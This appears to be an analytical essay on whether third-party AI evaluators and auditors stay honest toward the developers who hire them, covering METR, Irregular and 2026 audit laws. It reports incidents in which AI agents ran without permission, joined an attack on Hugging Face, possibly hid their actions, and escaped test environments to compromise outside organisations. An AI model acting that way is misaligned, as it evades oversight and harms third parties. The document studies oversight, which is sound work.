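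METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR acknowledges in the report that it needs strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the study and smaller decisions. For example, METR set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

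METR's admissions are direct evidence that an evaluator can value a client's goodwill without receiving a fee. They aren't evidence that METR's conclusions were wrong, and it stands by those conclusions. METR also weakened any double reputation by publishing the admissions, because readers now know how it treated its clients. Readers still can't judge each decision, since they don't know what METR left out.

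METR has gained more freedom to publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was under non-disclosure agreements and gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. In the 2026 pilot, companies could remove their confidential information from the public report but couldn't veto it. A company that dislikes the report can still decline to take part next time.

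### A few developers who keep coming back

Frenkel's mechanism requires a small number of clients who return often. AI evaluation fits this condition well because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they release new ones several times a year.

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment. If each were equally likely to bring the next piece of work, r would be 20%. But METR's updates from January to early November 2026 include eight publications that assess a single developer's models, monitoring or risk reports, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. Counting the Hugging Face investigation brings OpenAI's total to three.

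If future work follows the same proportions, the chance that the next piece is for the same developer as the last one is

(6/9)² + (3/9)² ≈ 0.56.

In the example with a B of 10, the expected gain from leniency would then be 5.6. With an L of 40, outsiders would have to detect at least 14% of false verdicts to make honesty worthwhile. This estimate is rough, because a count of publications doesn't measure how much each one matters to METR.

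Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are the three developers whose models caused incidents in Irregular's tests, and Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. If each of the four brought in a quarter of Irregular's business, then by DeAngelo's calculation Irregular could safely refuse improper pressure from one of them only if the chance of exposure were above 25%. Irregular may have other customers, which would lower that figure. Nothing in the record suggests that any of the four has applied such pressure.

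Developers can also learn about an evaluator from its work for other developers. If it publishes a harsh report on one, the others can read the report before deciding whether to invite the evaluator in. This affects r in the same way as clients talking to each other.

### What the developer sees and the public doesn't

In the pilot study, METR first wrote a private report for each company, so each company saw its own report before anything was removed and knew whether METR had resisted its redactions. The public saw only the final version. METR promised to mention only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

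Companies could also leave the study silently at any time before they approved confidential information for publication. Suppose six companies joined and the two with the worst results left after seeing their drafts. Readers would see a report on four companies and wouldn't know that two were missing. As with ratings shopping, this would mislead outsiders even if the evaluator were honest.

Confidentiality further limits what outsiders can see. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. There are good security reasons for this, but outsiders who can't count the evaluations can't tell how many produced unfavourable results that nobody published.

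The Hugging Face investigation had narrower terms. OpenAI chose the investigation's dates, and the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together or hid their actions. They left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact any confidential information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators couldn't query the model responsible for most of the activity, and relied heavily on another OpenAI model to analyse the transcripts.

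Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also appeared, criticised these limits. One argued that the report wasn't truly independent because METR and Redwood Research, the other non-profit involved, relied on OpenAI's goodwill for free tokens and access to future incidents. This is essentially the private-reputation argument. The same reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice when the first set of data was inadequate.

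Wijk and colleagues reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and they listed their own limitations at length. However, Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it secret by choosing lenient investigators. The report is therefore good evidence that evaluators will publish embarrassing details of a known failure, but much weaker evidence that they would disclose a danger only the developer knew about.

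### Whether a missed danger comes to light

An evaluator's mistake is most likely to be discovered when a model is public, because thousands of people can test it and other evaluators may find what the first one missed. Models that developers use only internally are harder to check. If an evaluator overlooks a danger in one, outsiders may hear about it only if the model harms someone else or an employee speaks out.

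Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. He also quoted a *Time* article in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, and he asked for a list of them. His questions don't establish that OpenAI restricted information, but they show how little a senator could learn from the published report. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

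Time also limits what an evaluator can find. The investigators at OpenAI had six days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that fully investigating the incident, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

Different groups learned about the failures in Irregular's tests at different times. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet during the tests and compromised outside organisations. All three developers attributed this to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Meta told Infosecurity Magazine that it had learned of its incident from Irregular (*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). The public first heard about Meta's incident from the news site The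 Information, according to Fortune (2026).

These were failures of care, and there is no sign that Irregular was being lenient to please its clients. The developers also blamed Irregular publicly, so its standing probably fell with both clients and outsiders, whereas in a double reputation the two would move in opposite directions. But the episode shows how little outsiders can verify. When The Record asked whether any other companies had the same problem, a spokesperson for Irregular said its investigation was continuing and declined to give details. A critic complained in a later Record article that outside readers had no way to disprove anything in Irregular's account.

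In its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that its test environments had unintentionally allowed internet access. OpenAI added that Irregular had paused the evaluations and that the affected third parties had been told. Semafor reported that Irregular had since cut off internet access for the models it tests. These steps could prevent a repeat, but outsiders have to rely on the companies' statements that they were taken.

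That summer, AISI detected unusual data transfers while testing OpenAI models. It published a technical report on unsanctioned activity in its test runs, and the findings were awkward for both OpenAI and AISI.

AISI's openness suggests that an evaluator can publish awkward findings about a developer it expects to work with again. Public funding may have made this easier, but a single report can't show whether it did, or how AISI treats findings it decides not to publish.

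### What an evaluator could lose

In the model by Mathis and colleagues, an agency stays honest if enough of its income comes from business it would lose if exposed. Donations can keep METR honest in the same way. If donors support it because they trust its findings, a false verdict would endanger nearly all its income. Suppose this raises L from 40 to 120. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss from leniency is 6, slightly more than the expected gain of 5.6 in the earlier example.

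But donors may also support METR because developers give it access. An evaluator that lost this access might find it harder to raise money, so part of its donation income could also depend on developers' goodwill. In that case, donations would increase B as well as L. There is no public evidence on how donors would react to such a loss.

AISI has no fees or donors to lose, but it could lose the confidence of ministers and the public. A government may also want AI companies to invest in its country, which gives a public evaluator a reason other than fees to value their goodwill. Irregular is more like a rating agency, since its revenue and share value presumably depend on keeping developers as customers. Outsiders' distrust would hurt it mainly if developers began to think its name no longer reassured anyone.

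FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, became the subject of a dispute when its funding came to light. Epoch AI, a research organisation, released it in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for its development, but Epoch didn't say so until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement.

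In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except a set that Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems and solutions.

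Critics had no proof that OpenAI had broken this agreement and no way to rule it out. The secrecy was the main problem for outsiders, because they had read the first results without knowing that the company with the best score had paid for the test. In the condition's terms, the contract kept p low until OpenAI had announced its result.

Epoch lost some trust, but people went on using FrontierMath. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI, its funder, had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%, much lower than the score OpenAI had announced. The two scores weren't directly comparable, because the released model was different and the tests may have used different problems and amounts of computing power. Still, publishing the lower score showed some independence, which is a point in favour of the reputational-capital view, although Epoch had just been through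 a public dispute and had more reason than usual to prove its independence.

Apollo's rules deal with some of these risks. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes f, the immediate reward for a favourable verdict. Apollo also refuses separate grants from the organisations it evaluates, which prevents the kind of influence seen in India, where rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought their other services. But neither rule affects the next contract, so a developer could still reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again.

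### Where the comparison with rating agencies breaks down

A bond's price falls when investors doubt its rating, and He and colleagues used this to infer that investors were suspicious of large issuers. No similar price shows whether outsiders trust an AI evaluation. People buy AI services mainly for what the services can do, and those who might suffer from an accident often aren't customers. Outsiders can therefore lose faith in an evaluator without any developer losing much money, which makes L smaller. B is probably smaller too, because a developer gains less from a favourable verdict that doesn't directly raise the price of its product.

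Many AI evaluations don't give a verdict in the usual sense. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that nobody formally expected METR's early tests to affect decisions about releasing models. A rating agency can be lenient by giving a bond a higher grade, whereas an AI evaluator might be lenient by agreeing to a narrower question or using gentler wording.

Developers may also want a strict evaluation. A company about to use a powerful model needs to know whether the model is dangerous, and its own employees may be too involved in the work to notice. At an Anthropic employee's suggestion, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR published a report about them in March 2026. In October it published similar work on OpenAI's systems.

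The October report suggests that the Hugging Face investigation didn't end METR's access to OpenAI. But the two sides may have agreed on the later work before METR published the earlier findings. Continued access could also mean either that OpenAI values strict evaluators or that it found METR's terms easy to accept.

An AI developer may want an evaluator to be strict in private but lenient in its public report. Finding a weakness before release lets the company fix it, while publishing it may embarrass the company or help attackers. Bond issuers rarely have this reason to want a strict private assessment, since they usually know the quality of their bonds.

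Most importantly, a developer may not know how dangerous its own model is. In Frenkel's model, an issuer that gets a good rating for a bad asset learns that the agency is lenient, whereas a developer that gets a favourable verdict may conclude that its model is safe.

To see how much this matters, return to the first illustration of Frenkel's argument, in which 70% of products were good. An honest evaluator always judged correctly, an opportunistic one passed half of the bad products, and everyone began with a belief of 0.6 that the evaluator was honest. Now suppose that the developer's own tests are right 80% of the time and indicate that a model is dangerous. There is a 63% chance that it really is. An honest evaluator would pass the model with probability 0.37 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.68. If the evaluator passes it, the developer's belief that the evaluator is honest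 becomes

(0.6 × 0.37) / (0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 0.68) ≈ 0.45.

| Who is judging the evaluator after a favourable verdict | Belief that the evaluator is honest |
|---|---|
| A client that is certain its product is bad | 0 |
| A developer whose tests are right 95% of the time and indicate danger | 0.23 |
| A developer whose tests are right 80% of the time and indicate danger | 0.45 |
| Outsiders who see only the verdict | 0.55 |

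When tests are 80% accurate, the developer learns only a little more than outsiders do. An evaluator would then have to inflate many verdicts to build a private reputation for leniency, and each inflated verdict would risk exposure.

The developer does know whether the evaluator accepted a narrow set of questions, softened a sentence or dropped an objection to a redaction. An evaluator can therefore become known among developers as easy to work with, even if nobody knows whether its verdicts are right. If private reputation influences AI evaluation, it is more likely to affect what evaluators agree to investigate and publish than to make them call a model safe when they believe it is dangerous.

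## Audit laws and proposals that change who hires the AI evaluator

An AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can usually hire a different evaluator next time. Several 2026 schemes set rules for this relationship. Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which requires the largest developers to have an annual audit. California enacted two laws on AI auditors, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026). Six technology companies also signed an accord at the White House, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length.

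An evaluator gains from leniency when r × B is greater than p × L. Rules can therefore help outsiders by making a client's goodwill less valuable, which lowers r or B, or by making a false verdict riskier, which raises p or L. All four schemes let the company choose its evaluator, so they mostly make false verdicts riskier.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can remove the evaluator |
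|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer in full, and the state and the public with redactions | The developer, by hiring another auditor the next year |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, at market rates | The company, with no duty to publish | The state, by suspending or ending its approval |
| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | The company | The state, by taking the auditor off a register |
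| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | A committee of the company's board | Presumably the company |

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, the process works like this:

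1. The developer publishes a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
2. Each year it hires an auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules, including its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
3. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may make it work on the premises and forbid it to take notes or copies.
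4. The auditor reports any material departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Outsiders gain more from the Illinois Act than they did from METR's pilot study, where a company could leave silently and METR didn't note every redaction. Under the Act, a missing report would be obvious. A signed report also gives people something to compare with later events, which raises p.

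The state can make this comparison more easily than the public. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the state's annual report will contain only anonymised totals, so readers won't know which auditor had approved the developers involved. Even the state, though, is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

The Act does much less about r and B. Like Apollo's rules, it bans fees that depend on the result. But the developer needs another audit every year, and the audit rules don't limit how long it can keep an auditor or how soon it can replace one. A developer that fails to have an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor that is too lenient.

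A developer can also get an easy audit without any help from the auditor, because the developer writes the framework it is audited against. If it promises to test models for hacking "where appropriate", it will pass more easily than a rival that promises a particular test before every release. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed a written rule is judging past conduct, and a second auditor could repeat the check. This makes a false verdict easier to detect than an overgenerous forecast.

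Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Act, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026). The two companies may have wanted a verdict that outsiders would believe, as the reputational-capital view suggests. They may also have preferred a law that let them choose the auditor to a stricter one that didn't.

### Approved auditors in California

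California enacted two laws on September 9, 2026, that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Senator McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

The agency will be able to suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor record-keeping. This power raises L, because an organisation that loses its designation may lose business from many clients at once. The designation resembles the bond in DeAngelo's argument, except that an official can decide to take it away.

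SB 813 also gives companies a reason to want an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Unlike the bond rules in the regulatory-licence argument, a court can consider how careful the audit was. A developer expecting lawsuits therefore has some reason to choose an auditor that a judge would trust.

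AB 1405 covers audits of the controls companies need to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a public register may do these audits. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and can't punish employees who report violations. These rules raise p because exposure requires a record of what the auditor did and someone willing to reveal it.

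AB 1405 gives outsiders more power over who can be an auditor than over what they can learn from an audit. The audit report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The auditor must describe any gaps in the access it received, but outsiders may never see that description.

The legislature also dropped a rule that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. Individuals still can't seek or accept such a job during the audit, and someone who recently did the relevant work at the company can't audit it. But an auditor could start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends, and the company's goodwill can take the form of a well-paid job for one person even if the audit firm gains nothing.

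### Reporting to the board, and working inside the company

President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an AI safety accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company promises to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

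A board committee may want stricter findings than the company's managers do, especially if it worries about a scandal. If the committee also chose the auditor, managers would have less chance to reward leniency. But directors still represent the client, and the four commitments don't include publishing the reports. The accord could therefore make evaluators stricter in private without making their public statements more reliable.

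The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audits. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it includes equivalent rules on audits and incident reporting. According to the accord's text, as quoted by IANS, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could learn far more than the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and might notice dangers in models that a company uses only internally. An honest evaluator's findings should therefore be more accurate.

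However, p doesn't rise just because the evaluator knows more. Embedding could also increase the evaluator's dependence on the client. Suppose an evaluator works for only one developer, so r is 1. If B is 10 and L is 40, the evaluator has reason to be honest only if p is above 25%, compared with 5% for the evaluator with five equal clients in the earlier example.

Embedded evaluators would depend less on the developer if someone else chose and paid them and the developer couldn't dismiss them early. If the developer could dismiss them, a required announcement would at least warn outsiders that something might be wrong. A right to publish would also help, as long as the developer could redact only genuine secrets and the evaluator could say whether the redactions were misleading.

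METR has already done something similar. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), it read an unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

### Paying evaluators differently

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), would have auditors examine a whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet achieve the top two levels.

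Brundage and colleagues agree that fees shouldn't depend on results, but they think this isn't enough because an auditor may still think that future work or access depends on favourable findings. They want standard contracts so that companies can't shop for an auditor who will accept weak terms. They also say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would raise both p and L.

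The paper discusses several alternatives to having developers pay, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work. Payment could come from insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company, which might benefit from more audits. The paper says auditors should disclose this kind of interest, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

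A pool doesn't help much if developers still choose their auditors. Suppose a regulator collects $10 million from five developers and pays $2 million to the auditor each one selects. The money comes from the regulator, but a lenient auditor can still earn $2 million by pleasing a developer. To lower r × B, the pool's managers would also have to assign the auditors.

Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act, so it could in principle collect money for auditors the same way. It would need a new law to hire the auditors itself.

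Assignment was part of the Gujarat experiment, and American legislators considered it for structured products. With AI evaluators, it might leave access to models as an important reward for leniency. In the earlier example, fees contributed 6 to B and access contributed 4. If a regulator assigned the compulsory audits but developers still decided who could study their unreleased models at other times, B would fall from 10 to 4. Using the rough estimate of 0.56 for METR's r, the expected gain from leniency would be 2.24, still slightly more than the expected loss of 2. Assignment would work better if evaluators also had a legal right to the access they need, or if different organisations did the compulsory and voluntary work.

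Insurers have a stronger reason to want accurate audits, because they pay if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals" for auditing services. But an insurer cares only about losses it covers. Suppose a better audit would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $200 million would save only $1 million, so it wouldn't pay an extra $2 million for the audit. An insurer that wanted to keep a large developer as a customer might also prefer an auditor the developer liked.

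### Whether compulsory audits weaken outsiders' trust

The regulatory-licence argument applies to compulsory audits too, because a developer has to buy one even if nobody believes the result. Suppose developers hire auditors only to comply with the law, so an auditor exposed as lenient loses only a quarter of its business. L then falls from 40 to 10, and leniency becomes profitable with fewer than 20 equal clients instead of fewer than 5.

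However, the law guarantees work for auditors as a group, not for any particular auditor. Listed companies, too, must have their accounts audited, but clients still left ChuoAoyama and KPMG's German arm after those firms' scandals. Those clients had shareholders to reassure, whereas AI developers face less pressure of this kind. The accounting evidence therefore shows that a legal duty to be audited and reputational discipline can coexist, but not that they will in AI.

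AI evaluators may already lose little when outsiders distrust them, in which case the law can't weaken that discipline much. A legal duty to be audited also takes away one of the developer's strongest threats. Under voluntary evaluation, a developer can refuse to work with anyone who insists on strict terms. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois can replace its auditor but can't go without one. If every qualified auditor insisted on the same access and the same right to report, the developer would have to accept those terms.

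The effect on L depends mostly on whether someone other than the client can end an auditor's business. If exposure led a regulator to bar the auditor from all compulsory work, L would return to 40 in the example. Illinois has compulsory audits but no register of approved auditors. California will have a register, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state doesn't require independent audits. A state with both compulsory audits and a register would create demand for auditors and could punish those who misused that demand.

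Even this might fail if there were too few auditors. A regulator that relied on only four firms to audit all developers could be reluctant to ban one of them, and the firms would know about that reluctance.

### Rotation when there are few firms

As with rating agencies, rotation only delays the reward for leniency, and the delay is short when there are few evaluators. Suppose each auditor can serve three years at a time, the client's goodwill is worth 10 and the discount factor is again 0.9. A developer that likes two auditors could alternate between them, so each would return after three years and goodwill would be worth 10 × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3. If four auditors took turns in a fixed order, the gap would be nine years and goodwill would be worth about 3.9. Both figures exceed the expected loss of 2, so leniency would remain profitable despite the delay.

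Rotation could do more good by giving someone else a chance to find the first auditor's mistakes. Suppose the next auditor detects and reports 20% of false verdicts that outsiders would otherwise have missed. The overall chance of detection rises from 5% to

1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24.

With L at 40, the expected loss is now 9.6, more than the 7.3 the auditor could gain from goodwill. In this example, rotation works because of the second auditor's check, not because the client has to wait.

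The next auditor would need its predecessor's evidence, the freedom to report what it found, and the willingness to criticise a firm that might later review the new auditor's work. Two firms that keep replacing each other could easily decide to overlook each other's mistakes, and a developer that chose the replacement could pick one unlikely to report faults. An independent body that rechecked a random sample of audits would avoid some of these problems.

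AI evaluators also can't always replace each other. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research focuses on deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. Replacing one with the other would leave a gap in the tests. It might be more practical to keep specialists as subcontractors and rotate the lead auditor, who decides what to investigate and signs the report.

With so few frontier developers, a limit on how much an auditor can earn from one client would also be hard to meet. In other industries, regulators often become concerned when a client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. An auditor needs at least ten clients to stay within the first limit and seven to stay within the second. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI auditing may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take other kinds of work.

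### Security, cost and the shortage of experts

An auditor with deep access could leak a developer's secrets or give thieves another way to steal its models. Rotation increases this risk because more people see each company's information and some then move to its competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already let outsiders examine confidential information during mergers, using isolated rooms and teams that stay out of commercial decisions. AI auditors could also work on company premises or through secure computers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested one such system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

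These precautions can also make leniency harder to detect. If an auditor can't copy documents or keep notes, nobody can later check whether it ignored what it saw. The evidence could instead stay at the developer's site under seal, where an inspector could examine it but the developer couldn't change it. This would protect the developer's secrets while still letting someone verify the audit for outsiders.

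Audit costs matter most for small companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might abandon a product because they couldn't afford even a basic audit. The Illinois Act avoids this by exempting companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits. For a company just above that threshold, a $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue, which is affordable but twice the maximum fine for a first failure to have one. A developer with something to hide might prefer to pay the fine, unless it worried about what outsiders would conclude from the missing audit.

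The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the Illinois Act "describes a profession that does not exist". According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce's representative made a similar objection to AB 1405, telling legislators that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, perhaps 15 to 20 of them at Apollo.

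Auditors have some time to hire people and agree on standards before the laws take effect. Brundage and colleagues think the field could soon provide basic audits for most frontier developers, though not the most demanding audits. They suggest that large accounting firms could work with specialist evaluators. By DeAngelo's argument, a large firm could resist pressure more easily because each AI developer would bring in only a small share of its income.

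That protection would be weaker if the firm's other clients saw its AI work as unrelated to its ordinary accounting and stayed after a failed AI audit. AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own work, but a large firm could still have a reason to be lenient if it hoped to sell the developer other services, such as consulting, after the audit.
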